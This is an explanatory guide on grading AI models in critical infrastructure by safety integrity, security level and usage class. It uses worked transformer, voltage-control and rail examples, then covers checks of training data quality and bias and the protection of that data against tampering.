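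The second and third steps produce separate ratings. An operator shouldn't average them, because a model that can do little physical harm may still hold data that an attacker badly wants.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. The level limits the probability that a function that acts only occasionally, such as an automatic shutdown, fails when needed. For a function that works continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61511-1, the IEC's standard for the process industry, uses the same limits for each level (IEC, 2003).

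| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

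IEC (2022) gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years without any protection. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers that to about one death every 800 years. A factor of 80 falls in SIL 1, although one of IEC's slides puts it in SIL 2.

A SIL describes a complete safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve or brake. A supplier that advertises a "SIL 2 model" is using the term loosely and may only mean that the computer running the model is suitable. According to BSI, the SIL concept in the draft third edition can apply to hardware running any class of AI, including AI that nobody knows how to assure.

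### Security levels

IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, defines its security levels (SLs) by the attacker's means. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* describes SL 1 as protection against casual or accidental violations, SL 2 as protection against deliberate attacks with simple means and generic skills, and SL 3 as protection against sophisticated attacks by people who know industrial systems. SL 4 covers sophisticated attackers who also have extensive resources and high motivation. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, part of an equipment maker's manual, associates SL 2 with lone hackers, SL 3 with hacktivists and terrorists, and SL 4 with nation states.

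An operator sets a target level for each zone, which is a group of equipment with similar security needs. The operator can also set different levels within a zone, such as a higher level for confidentiality than for availability.

These levels carry no failure probabilities, so an SL cannot be converted into a SIL. They also depend on assumptions about attackers' skill that AI is undermining. According to Thapa and colleagues, advanced AI lowers the barriers to expertise for attackers. A plant that chose SL 2 because it expected only amateurs should reconsider, since an amateur with a capable model may now be able to do what used to require a specialist.

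### Sorting AI by its use and by how far engineers can assure it

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with AI directly. It first asks how a safety system uses the AI:

- **Level A:** the AI is part of the working safety system. At A1 it can make decisions automatically, and at A2 it can't, as with some diagnostic tools.
- **Level B:** engineers use the AI only to develop the safety system. B1 and B2 make the same distinction about automatic decisions.
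- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making it act more often.
- **Level D:** the AI is separate enough that it can't affect the safety function.

The report then classifies AI by how well existing methods can assure it. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. They are insufficient for class II, but engineers can compensate with additional methods. The report identifies no adequate methods for class III, so it allows such AI only at level D. The same limit applies to AI that keeps learning during use. One product can contain several classes. For example, the software libraries under a neural network may be class I while the network itself is class II or III.

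The report describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them but was still in development in 2026. DIN lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project. According to the Serbian standards institute, Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

This delay affects IEC 61508 too. The draft third edition covers class I software, but it covers class II only in combination with TS 22440. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition, and the 2010 edition remains in force until then. In 2026, an operator that wanted to follow the standards when using class II AI in a safety function would have needed both documents, which were still drafts.

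### The transformer example

The worst credible outcome for the electricity company's ranking model is that it misses a failing transformer, which catches fire and injures someone. Protective relays should disconnect the transformer before that happens. The 40 failures in five years average eight a year. If relays fail to act in one case in 100, a fault continues unchecked about once every 12.5 years. If planners trusted the model and stopped routine inspections, and failures doubled to 16 a year, this would happen about every six years, even though the relays were just as reliable.

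This puts the model at usage level C, because it can change how often the relays must act. The company could make a good case for level D if it set a minimum inspection schedule that the model's rankings couldn't relax. That would cost little, and it would matter a lot if the model were class III.

Changing the rankings would be a slow and uncertain way for an attacker to cause a fire. But a stolen list of the transformers closest to failure would help a saboteur choose targets, so the list deserves more protection than the model's modest role suggests.

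### A model that sets voltage

Suppose the company lets a second model adjust the voltage at its substations automatically. Too high a voltage can damage equipment and start fires, and too low a voltage can contribute to a blackout. Staff watching hundreds of substations would probably notice too late. The main safeguard is a conventional relay that disconnects the supply when the voltage passes a fixed limit.

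IEC 61511-1 gives a way to calculate how much the relay must reduce risk. Engineers must not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the company tolerates one harmful event per substation in 1,000 years, the relay must reduce the risk by a factor of about 88, which is SIL 1. But this assumes that the model is as dependable as an ordinary controller. If the company can show only that the model makes no more than one dangerous error a year, it must spend more on a relay that reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000, at the very top of SIL 2.

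The calculation is only illustrative, since IEC wrote the rule for process plants and has replaced the 2003 edition. The model is at usage level C if the relay is truly separate. A planner's list can have the same rating, so the usage level alone can't determine the requirements. The two differ in security, because an intruder who controlled this model could disrupt the supply immediately.

### Obstacle detection for trains

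A train travelling at 160 km/h that brakes at one metre per second squared needs 44 seconds and almost a kilometre to stop. Control room staff are unlikely to see a fallen tree and react in time. Signalling keeps trains apart, but it generally can't detect a tree or a person. Without a driver, the AI detector therefore performs the safety function itself, which puts it at usage level A1. False alarms also matter, because emergency braking can throw standing passengers to the floor.

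Level C is easier to justify if a driver remains responsible and the detector only adds warnings, at least until drivers start to depend on the detector. Whether or not a driver remains responsible, an attacker might fool a camera without using a computer, by placing an object or a painted pattern beside the track, which network security would not prevent.

The following grades are judgements that the standards do not dictate. Each set of data, component and development requirements adds to those on its left.

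| | Transformer ranking | Automatic voltage control | Obstacle detection without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible outcome | Fire after a missed fault | Fires, damaged equipment or a blackout | Fatal collision |
| Independent safeguard | Relays and inspections | Separate relay | Usually none |
| Usage level | C, or D with fixed inspections | C | A1 |
| Safety integrity | No SIL for the model | SIL 1 or 2 for the relay | Very high target for the whole function, from detection to braking |
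| Security | SL 2, with SL 3 for the confidentiality of the list | SL 3 | SL 3 or 4, plus tests with physical tricks |
| Data | Correct failure dates and known gaps | Storms, equipment faults and unusual loads | People, vehicles and debris in all weather and light |
| Components | Known source for the download | Supplier's agreement on updates | Full record of every component |
| Development | Restricted access and reviewed retraining | Signed weights and repeated tests after every change | Independent safety assessment before every new version |

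### Should AI perform safety functions?

The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC advises against letting language models make safety decisions but is less categorical about other AI. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include some conventional safety systems that follow fixed rules, but the dispute is about models that learn from data.

The best argument against using AI models in critical infrastructure is that a model that learns from examples often has no complete specification for engineers to check. Specification is already the stage where conventional systems go wrong most often. IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, which attributed 44 per cent to faulty specifications and only 15 per cent to design and implementation. It is also very hard to prove by testing that a model meets a strict limit on its failure rate.

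Supporters of AI can reply that some hazards have no good conventional safeguard. A train driver travelling at full speed often can't stop in time after seeing a child on the track, and a detector with a longer range could save lives. Refusing to use AI can therefore leave people less safe.

Bounded use offers a compromise. The AI operates the equipment within limits that a conventional device enforces, and the safety case relies on that device. An operator might also let AI trigger a shutdown but never block one, in which case a wrong output causes an unnecessary stop. (An unnecessary stop can itself be dangerous, as with a train in a tunnel.)

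This only works if the AI and the device don't fail for the same reason. Under IEC 61511-1, engineers consider, for example, whether the deposits that plug a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors. If the voltage model and the relay use the same faulty sensor, the relay may offer no protection. The joint guidance also recommends thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. Handing control to a person is less reliable than this. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who hasn't noticed black ice and so takes over from a cautious autonomous car.

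On balance, the case for bounded use is convincing where a simple device can measure the danger, as with voltage, pressure or temperature. It is much weaker for obstacle detection, because no simple device can recognise a person on the track.

Aviation regulators are proceeding gradually. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes models that have finished training from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with less critical uses. A fixed model with a limited task seems most likely to win approval under either approach.

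EU rail law has so far set no separate test for AI. Developers can follow recognised codes, compare their system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Under the last option, if a technical failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, they must show that the failure will happen no more than once in a billion operating hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running. Many driverless metros avoid the problem by keeping people off the track with fences and platform doors.

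### How grading goes wrong

An advisory tool that staff always follow is in effect a controller. Suppose that one recommendation in 50 is dangerous. If staff catch nine out of ten of these, as the operator assumes, one recommendation in 500 gets through. If tired staff catch only two out of ten, about one in 63 gets through.

To test whether staff rely on the tool too much, an operator can plant errors in training exercises and count how many of the errors staff catch. Frequent agreement with the tool doesn't prove overreliance, because the tool may usually be right. The operator should claim only as much protection from staff checks as the exercise results support. The joint guidance suggests teaching staff to check outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses.

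If safety depends on a person following a model's advice, the model should meet the requirements for a safety function. This extends the reasoning in existing safety standards. According to IEC, IEC 61508 can cover decision-support tools whose errors would affect safety. IEC 61511-1 treats an alarm as part of the safety system when staff must act on it to keep the plant safe after a fault in that system.

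Grading models one at a time can also miss failures they share. If the company installs its voltage model at 200 substations that each supply 5 megawatts, one faulty copy could affect 5 megawatts, but a bad update to every copy could affect 1,000 megawatts at once. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromised AI supply chain can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. Shared failures don't require an attacker or AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines and hospitals.

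Adding a second model may reduce risk less than it appears to. IEC 61511-1 lets engineers use a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system together in place of a SIL 3 system, since reducing a risk by a factor of 100 and then by a factor of 10 reduces it by a factor of 1,000. This holds only if the two systems fail independently. Two models trained on the same readings, or built from the same downloaded model, will tend to miss the same faults.

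An operator should set the requirements for a shared model according to the harm that all its copies could do together. It should also stagger updates and keep a fallback from a different source. But the operator can't see how many others use the same model. The supplier often knows, and a regulator could require it to report the number.

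## Check the training data for errors, gaps and bias

An operator can decide how good the training data has to be once it knows how much harm the model could do. The transformer ranking needs correct failure dates and a list of known gaps, so the company must find errors and gaps among 87.6 million readings, too many to inspect individually. The checks in this section are for accidental errors. Tampering needs separate defences, because an intruder who alters data will try to make the false readings pass these checks.

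### The standards and their formulas

The ISO/IEC 5259 series is the main set of international standards on data for machine learning. Part 1 covers terms and concepts, and became a European standard in May 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025). Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, and companies such as SGS offer certification against it. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), contains the data quality measures. An organisation using it chooses the characteristics that matter for its task, picks a measure for each and sets its own acceptance criteria to suit the intended use.

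Part 2 also leaves much of the method open. For example, one measure is the share of values that are "syntactically accurate", but the standard gives no rule for deciding which values qualify. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) sorts the standard's measures by what they require. A computer can calculate some, such as the share of missing values, from the data alone. Others also need a limit or a clean set of reference data. A third group, which includes the measure for representativeness, needs human judgement.

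ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) is more concrete, with a formula or scoring method for each of 18 metrics:

- **Content:** completeness, accuracy, consistency, uniqueness, redundancy, precision, integrity and reliability.
- **Access and history:** timeliness, availability, coverage, lineage and traceability.
- **Labels and bias:** label quality, measurement bias and representation bias.
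- **Privacy:** anonymity and confidentiality.

Some entries on the list overlap. Redundancy and uniqueness are both based on the share of duplicate records, and lineage and traceability both count the data items with a documented history. The document is a technical report, so nobody can yet claim conformity with it. However, Markovic (2026) notes in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that the group behind the report also built an open-source scoring tool.

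ETSI tried the metrics on two public datasets, one of aircraft engine readings and one from the 1994 US census. The engine data, which has 20,631 rows from 100 engines, scored 100 per cent for completeness, accuracy, precision, availability and integrity. These scores are less impressive because the readings come from a NASA simulation, and simulated sensors don't lose their connection. ETSI acknowledges that a perfect score is typical of simulated data, but Markovic says only that the engine data performed well when summarising the results. ETSI also had to simulate a network to measure timeliness. Six of the 1,000 simulated deliveries took longer than the permitted 100 milliseconds.

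A worse problem is that the accuracy test cannot detect a consistent error. ETSI took 192 readings from one temperature sensor, calculated their mean (642.45) and standard deviation (0.5), and found no readings more than three standard deviations from the mean. But a sensor that always read ten degrees too high would also pass, because its mean would be ten degrees too high as well. The report gives the expected range as 640 to 645 °C in one place and 640 to 645 °R (Rankine, which counts Fahrenheit degrees from absolute zero) in another. A reading of 642 °R is about 84 °C, so the two ranges are more than 500 °C apart, yet the data scores 100 per cent with either unit.

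### Errors in readings

Accuracy means closeness to the true value, so measuring it requires some independent knowledge of the truth. Suppose a technician compares two oil-temperature sensors with a calibrated thermometer on four occasions. Sensor A reads 2 °C too high every time. Sensor B reads 2 °C too high twice and 2 °C too low twice. Two formulas describe the results:

- Mean absolute error = the average size of the error, ignoring its sign. It is 2 °C for both sensors.
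- Mean bias = the average of (reading − true value). It is +2 °C for sensor A and zero for sensor B.

The company can correct sensor A by subtracting 2 °C. It can't correct sensor B's individual readings, but the errors will largely cancel out in a daily average. A company that calculated only the first number would miss this difference.

If a sensor's calibration records show that it was correct in January 2024 but 4 °C too high in January 2026, the error could have begun at any time in between. Subtracting 4 °C from two years of readings would corrupt any that were correct. It is safer to mark the whole period as doubtful and check whether the model's rankings change when those readings are left out.

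Clock errors are easy to overlook because every reading can be correct. Suppose the substations record in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and the repair crews write down local time, which in a German summer is two hours ahead. The crews then record a failure at 14:00 UTC as 16:00. When engineers extract the readings from "before" the failure, they include two hours from a transformer that has already tripped. The model learns that a current of zero predicts failure, so it performs very well in tests that use the same records but gives no warning in service. To find such errors, the company can compare the times that different devices recorded for one event, such as a voltage dip that affected every substation.

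Unit errors can pass the most common check, which tests whether a value lies within a permitted range. Jung and colleagues damaged a 1,000-row table of hospital data in six ways and measured how their software's scores changed. In one test they divided half the values in two numerical columns by 100, as if someone had confused units. The range check's score did not change, because the smaller values were still within the range. The outlier check's score fell by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. A range check can also miss confused temperature units. Transformer oil at 15 °C is at 59 °F, and 59 in a Celsius column would be a normal reading for a warm transformer. Comparing each sensor's reading with the air temperature and with neighbouring sensors would reveal the mistake.

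### Failures recorded as something else

A label is the answer that a model learns to predict. In this example, the label is whether a transformer failed, and it comes from maintenance records written for other purposes. A crew that finds a burnt-out transformer a week before its scheduled replacement may record a planned replacement. ETSI measures label quality as the share of checked labels that an expert judges correct.

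That percentage can hide a serious problem. Suppose ten failures were recorded as planned replacements, so there were really 50 failures, not 40. Counting one label per transformer, 1,990 of 2,000 labels are correct, or 99.5 per cent, but a fifth of the failures are missing. A model trained on these records also learns to treat the warning signs before those ten failures as normal. If the same records are used for testing, correct predictions of those ten failures are counted as errors.

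A small sample of files can't rule out hidden failures. Suppose the company made 200 planned replacements in five years, and an engineer reads 50 of the files at random and finds no hidden failures. At 95 per cent confidence, there could still be as many as ten in the full 200. Reading every file at an hour each would take one engineer five weeks, which is a modest amount of work when the model has only 40 known failures to learn from. A second engineer should read the same files independently, because the records they disagree on are probably too vague to use.

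### Why an overall percentage misleads

Completeness has a simple formula, which *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, gives as follows:

Completeness = 1 − (missing values ÷ total values)

*Metric Hub* also warns that the result does not show where the values are missing, or whether they are missing for a reason. In the transformer example, 30 per cent of readings are missing in the 48 hours before each failure:

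- Hours before failures: 40 × 48 = 1,920
- Missing hours: 30 per cent of 1,920 = 576
- Share of all readings: 576 ÷ 87,600,000 = 0.00066 per cent

If nothing else is missing, the dataset is 99.9993 per cent complete. Losing all 1,920 hours would only reduce that to 99.998 per cent, but the model would then have no readings from the two days before any failure.

The figure of 30 per cent doesn't show how the missing hours are spread across the failures. The 576 hours could be about 14 hours from each failure, which would leave the model with incomplete data on every one. They could also be all 48 hours from 12 of the 40 failures, which would leave it with no late warning signs for those 12. The company should therefore list the gaps for each failure.

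It should also find out why the readings are missing. A fault that is destroying a transformer may first destroy its sensor or cut the power to its transmitter. The resulting gap is a symptom of the fault, but a model may learn to treat any gap as a warning. The next telephone network outage would then cause a false alarm at every affected substation. Filling the gaps with average values is no better, because the model then learns that the transformer was healthy until it failed. A simple test is to compare the share of readings missing before failures with the share missing in randomly chosen 48-hour periods. If the shares are 30 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the gaps are linked to the failures.

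Missing data can be hard to detect. Many databases store nothing when a sensor sends no reading, so to measure completeness the company must divide by the number of readings it should have, not by the number of rows in the file. Duplicates can hide missing records by raising the count, so *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) recommends counting unique records. Some systems write a symbol in place of a missing value. The census data in ETSI's second test has question marks in 4,262 of its 455,854 cells, which makes it 99.1 per cent complete, but a program that looked only for empty cells would have missed them all. A stuck sensor also keeps producing values. ETSI suggests checking that readings vary by a minimum amount, because a reading that never changes may be a fault.

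### What missing and noisy data did in experiments

Recent experiments on power grids support the view that which data is missing matters more than how much is missing. *Impact of Data Sparsity on Machine Learning for Fault Detection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2025) describes 4,000 simulated short circuits on a small transmission grid. One model had to detect a fault, and another had to identify which of four lines it was on. With complete data, both had F1 scores above 0.99. F1 combines the share of real faults found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

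Removing all the voltage measurements made almost no difference to either model. Removing the current measurements left detection intact but cut the score for identifying the line from 0.997 to 0.443. The researchers also blanked out part of a 50-millisecond recording, starting 5 milliseconds in. A gap of 40 milliseconds reduced the detection score by less than 1 per cent, but a gap of 45 milliseconds, which ran to the end of the recording, reduced it by about a third, to 0.672.

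Other results are more reassuring. In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025), a fault-classification model stayed within 0.06 per cent of its normal score after losing either the voltage or the current measurements. Taking fewer samples per second had little effect until the rate fell very low. At 100 samples a second instead of 6,400, the classification score dropped from 0.989 to 0.894, and the average error in locating a fault rose from about 8 to about 15 per cent of the line's length. *Robust Fault Detection and Classification in Power Systems* (2026) tested six kinds of model with 2 to 5 per cent noise in the training data, and they still scored above 0.99.

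Noise hurt performance more in a study of vehicle maintenance, *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026). The F1 score fell from above 0.90 on clean simulated data to between 0.848 and 0.879 at noise levels the study considers typical of industrial sensors. This is probably because a short circuit changes the current enormously within milliseconds, while wear produces small changes over months. The transformer ranking depends on detecting wear, so the grid studies give the company little assurance that it will tolerate noise.

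An experiment by Jung and colleagues is closer to the company's ranking task, though it comes from health care. Their model ranked synthetic patient records by the risk of a fall, and about 1 per cent of the patients fell. With clean data, it ranked a patient who fell above one who didn't 88 per cent of the time. This dropped to 78 per cent when half the values in the affected columns were wrong or missing; guessing would score 50 per cent. The researchers damaged only the data given to the model after training, so the result gives little evidence about training on bad records. None of these experiments altered maintenance labels, so the company would have to test for itself how much harm ten hidden failures do. It could, for example, relabel a few known failures as planned replacements, retrain the model and compare the rankings.

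### Whether the data represents the real conditions

Data is representative if it has the same mix of equipment and conditions that the model will handle in use. Testing this requires something to compare the data with, but *Data Quality Assessment* (2024) points out that summary statistics are often enough. For example, the company could compare its temperature data with a weather service's summary figures, without obtaining every hourly temperature.

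One standard measure of the difference, which Jung and colleagues also use in their software, is to add up the gaps between the shares in each category and halve the total. Suppose 60 per cent of the training hours were cool, 39 per cent mild and 1 per cent very hot, while the company expects 55, 42 and 3 per cent in future. The gaps are 5, 3 and 2 points, so the difference is 5 per cent. The company should also compare each category separately, because this small overall difference includes a tripling of very hot hours, when transformers are under the most strain.

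ETSI's coverage metric is even weaker for this purpose. It divides the number of categories present by the number expected, so a dataset with only one failure from each make of transformer would score 100 per cent.

### Too few failures to learn from

Transformers mostly run normally, so failure data are scarce. *Power Transformer Health Index and Life Span Assessment* (2025), a review of the field, identifies this shortage as a notable obstacle to machine learning. The electricity company has 10,000 transformer-years of data and 40 failures, a rate of 0.4 per cent a year. A model that always predicted "no failure this year" would be right 99.6 per cent of the time but useless, because it would miss every failure.

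The shortage is worse for any particular kind of transformer. Suppose only 4 of the 40 failures come from one make, and the model catches all 4. This is a detection rate of 100 per cent, but it is weak evidence. If the model's true detection rate for that make is p, the chance of catching four in a row is p × p × p × p, or p⁴. The 95 per cent lower bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

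- p⁴ = 0.05
- p = 0.05^(1/4) = 0.47

A model that misses more than half of such failures would still catch four out of four about one time in 20. Catching all 40 failures would give a lower bound of 93 per cent on the detection rate. For the lower bound to reach 90 per cent for this one make, the model would have to catch 29 out of 29. At four failures every five years, the company would need about 36 years to record 29.

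Even 47 per cent is optimistic unless the four failures were independent and the model didn't train on them. They weren't independent if one storm caused them all. If the company sets aside a fifth of its failures for testing, the test set will probably include only one from this make, and catching one out of one gives a lower bound of 5 per cent.

More data doesn't always help a model predict rare failures. The vehicle maintenance study also tested its models on 10,000 records from milling machines, and they did little better than chance on a category with only 19 failures. The study calls this dataset "real-world", but *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) reports that what appears to be the same dataset is synthetic, and that its designers made those 19 failures occur at random, regardless of the sensor readings. Even a million records of such failures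 would not help a model predict them. When a model does badly on a rare failure, engineers should therefore check whether anything they measure changes beforehand.

### How bias gets into maintenance records

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups. This is broader than the everyday sense of prejudice against people, and it covers a model that is worse at detecting failures in one make of transformer. The report describes many sources of bias, and three kinds are especially likely in infrastructure data.

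Selection bias arises when the records aren't a fair sample. Companies often install sensors first on their largest or most troublesome equipment. The training data then includes few small, trouble-free transformers, although the company may own thousands of them. Companies can check for this bias by listing the share of each equipment type that has sensors.

Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias in which the failures are missing from the data. Suppose the company bought 100 transformers of one type in 1985. Thirty burned out before the company's five years of readings began, and the other 70 have run without trouble since. The readings cover 350 transformer-years with no failures, so the AI model learns to classify this type, or perhaps old transformers in general, as safe. The purchase ledger would show that 30 per cent of them failed. The survivors may be the better-built units,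 so their record may not apply to a second-hand unit of the same type.

Historical bias comes from past decisions. Suppose two districts each have 500 transformers, of which 20 are developing a fault. Crews inspect all 500 in the first district but only 100 in the second, and find 20 faults in the first and 4 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the first district five times as risky, and planners will then send more inspectors there. Dividing by the number of inspections reveals the error, because crews found four faults per 100 inspections in both districts. ISO/IEC's bias report gives a similar example from criminal justice, where records of reoffending include only the people the police caught.

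### Equal service between districts

ETSI rates its ethical and social metrics as having low applicability to industrial sensor data. That is reasonable for a jet engine on a test bench, but transformers supply electricity to people, so a model that works badly in one district leaves its residents with more power cuts. ISO/IEC's report calls this unfair quality of service, meaning that a system performs worse for some parties even if nobody withholds anything from them.

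Suppose the model catches 18 of the 20 failures in the towns (90 per cent) and 10 of the 20 in the countryside (50 per cent). One plausible cause is that rural substations have older sensors with more gaps in their data. The ISO/IEC report warns that bias can arise when data is missing more often for one group than for another. The company can check for such gaps before training a model. It has tens of millions of readings, so it can compare completeness between districts very precisely, but it has only a few failures with which to compare detection rates.

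ETSI measures representation bias by dividing one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's, and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a common warning sign. In the census data, 10.9 per cent of women and 30.6 per cent of men had high incomes, a ratio of 0.36. This may accurately describe incomes in 1994, so the ratio alone doesn't show that the data is wrong. Similarly, a district with old equipment should have more transformers near the top of the list. The company should instead compare the share of failed transformers that the model caught in each district. The ratio of these shares is 50 ÷ 90, or 0.56.

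Equal detection in towns and the countryside doesn't ensure that repairs are prioritised fairly. If planners rank transformers by the number of customers who would lose power, towns will nearly always come first. This prevents the most disruption for a given budget, but a rural household may wait much longer for a repair crew. ISO/IEC's report accepts that some such conflicts can't be resolved to everyone's satisfaction, and recommends being open about the priorities and deciding before testing how large a difference is acceptable. Better sensors or fixed inspections in the countryside would be a better way to close the gap than making the model worse in the towns, because they would harm no one.

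### What simulated data can and cannot repair

Since real failures are scarce, engineers often simulate them. This works best where they understand the physics. Oelhaf and colleagues could produce thousands of faults by varying the load, line length and short-circuit location, without causing any on a real grid. Simulation also allows fair comparisons, because researchers can remove one measurement and keep everything else the same.

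The results apply to the real grid only as far as the simulation resembles it. Oelhaf and colleagues note that many studies simulate 20,000 samples a second, while real devices typically take between 1,000 and 10,000. Their own experiment covers only three-phase short circuits, which are the most disruptive faults but make up only about 5 per cent of the total.

For the transformer ranking, engineers could simulate overheating from an overload quite well, but not a manufacturing defect that nobody has discovered. Simulation can also be circular. If an engineer believes that a rise in temperature precedes failure and writes a simulation accordingly, the model will learn to predict failure from a rise in temperature and will do very well on simulated tests, even if the engineer is wrong.

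A cheaper method, which the vehicle maintenance study used, creates artificial examples by blending existing ones. This can stop a model from ignoring a rare category, but blends of four failures contain no information beyond the original four. Simulated failures don't improve the calculation for the rare make either. A model that catches 4 real failures and 400 simulated ones still has a lower bound of 47 per cent on its detection rate for real failures. Operators can reasonably train on simulated data if they label it clearly, but they should keep as many real failures as possible for testing.

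### Can data be "free of errors and complete"?

Article 10 of the AI Act sets error-free data as the ideal for high-risk systems, qualified by the words "to the best extent possible". Taken literally, that ideal is unachievable. If only one in 10,000 of the company's 87.6 million readings is wrong, it has 8,760 wrong readings. At one second per reading, a person would need more than ten years of full-time work to look at the whole dataset, and would usually have no way to tell whether a temperature from 2023 was correct. Jung and colleagues tested a language model as a checker and estimated that it would need about two weeks for 41 million taxi records. The model could detect an implausible fare, but it can't determine what a thermometer should have shown on a particular night.

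Removing too many suspected errors can also make the data worse. ETSI treats values more than three standard deviations from the mean as potential errors. Even if all 87.6 million readings were correct and normally distributed, this rule would flag about 237,000 of them. Deleting the flagged readings would remove the unusual temperatures of a transformer that is about to fail. ISO/IEC's bias report warns that removing outliers and filling in missing values can introduce bias. Engineers should flag suspicious readings, keep the original values, and delete only readings they can show to be wrong.

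Looser wording could let a careless operator call its data good enough, because "possible" is vague and costs money to test. But nobody can meet the strict wording, so it doesn't separate careful operators from careless ones either. The experiments on power grids also suggest that some data losses hardly matter while others ruin a model, so a single standard of perfection would lead operators to put effort in the wrong places.

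It seems better to judge data by how well it suits its purpose. EU rail law already does this for the data that railways exchange. A February 2026 regulation, quoted on the *Data quality* page of the EU's railway agency (ERA), defines data quality as a degree of "fitness for use". For the electricity company, this would mean listing the known errors and gaps, explaining why it couldn't repair those that remain, and testing how much they matter. It could delete more readings, retrain the model and see whether the rankings change. If they barely change, the remaining gaps are tolerable. If they change a lot, the company needs better data or a less ambitious use for the model.

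### An acceptance sheet for the transformer example

The thresholds below are examples and are not taken from any standard. The results come from the invented cases above. The company should set its own thresholds before it sees the results, because otherwise it will be tempted to choose ones the data already meets.

| Check | Illustrative threshold | Result in the example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
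| Temperature sensors | Mean bias within 1 °C of a calibrated thermometer | Sensor A: +2 °C, fail | Correct the readings; mark periods of unknown error |
| Clocks | Failure times and readings agree to within 5 minutes | Two hours apart, fail | Convert all times to one standard |
| Units | Documented for every sensor and consistent with neighbouring sensors | One sensor in Fahrenheit, fail | Convert the readings and keep the originals |
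| Failure labels | Two engineers have read every failure and replacement file | Ten hidden failures, fail | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Overall completeness | 98 per cent of expected readings for each transformer | 99.9993 per cent across the fleet, probable pass | Check each transformer separately |
| Completeness before failures | 90 per cent of the last 48 hours, and all of the last 6, for each failure | 70 per cent, fail | Recover readings from the substations' own devices, or record the gap |
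| Weather conditions | Each category has at least half its expected share | Very hot hours: 1 per cent against 3, fail | Add data from hotter summers or regions |
| Evidence for each make | Lower bound of 80 per cent on detection, which takes at least 14 failures, all caught | 4 out of 4, or 47 per cent, fail | Keep fixed inspections for that make |
| Districts | Detection rates within 10 percentage points | 90 and 50 per cent, fail | Improve rural sensors; keep fixed inspections until then |
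| Simulated data | Labelled in training and absent from the final test | None used, pass | Repeat the check if engineers add any |

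## Protect the data against tampering

The acceptance sheet catches accidental errors, but an intruder can choose false values that pass it. Protection against tampering therefore depends more on who could have changed the data than on how the data looks.

### From the sensor to the training set

A transformer's oil temperature passes through several stages before it becomes training data. A sensor measures it, a controller in the substation converts the measurement to a number, and a network carries that number to the historian. Engineers later export the data, clean it and join it to the failure records. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) list historian exports, engineering workstations, alarm logs, staff annotations and automated preprocessing among the sources of industrial training data. They warn that errors or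 manipulation at any stage can contaminate the data.

| Hand-over | Who could change the reading | What would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer to sensor | Anyone who can reach the sensor | A second sensor, or a temperature that doesn't fit the load |
| Sensor to controller | Maintenance staff, or an intruder who can edit the controller's settings | Comparison with an approved copy of the settings |
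| Controller to historian | An intruder on the network | A signature added in the substation, or the substation's own stored readings |
| Inside the historian | Database administrators, or a thief with their passwords | An append-only log, or hashes kept on another system |
| Historian to export file | The engineer who runs the export | A second export by somebody else |
| Cleaning and labelling | Data engineers, contractors and repair crews | Rerunning the cleaning code on the originals, or reading the repair files |

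A historian administrator can falsify the readings of all 2,000 transformers, whereas a person at one sensor can falsify only one transformer's. The 40 failure records are the most sensitive data, because an intruder could ruin the model by altering them without touching any of the 87.6 million readings. The company should require two people to approve any change to those records, which would cost almost nothing.

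### What hashes, signatures and logs can prove

A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing one digit in the readings produces a different hash, so a match shows that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed. An intruder who can replace the file can often replace a hash stored beside it, so the company should keep its hashes elsewhere.

A digital signature also shows who vouched for the fingerprint. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature gives no protection if someone has stolen the private key or an employee knowingly signs false data.

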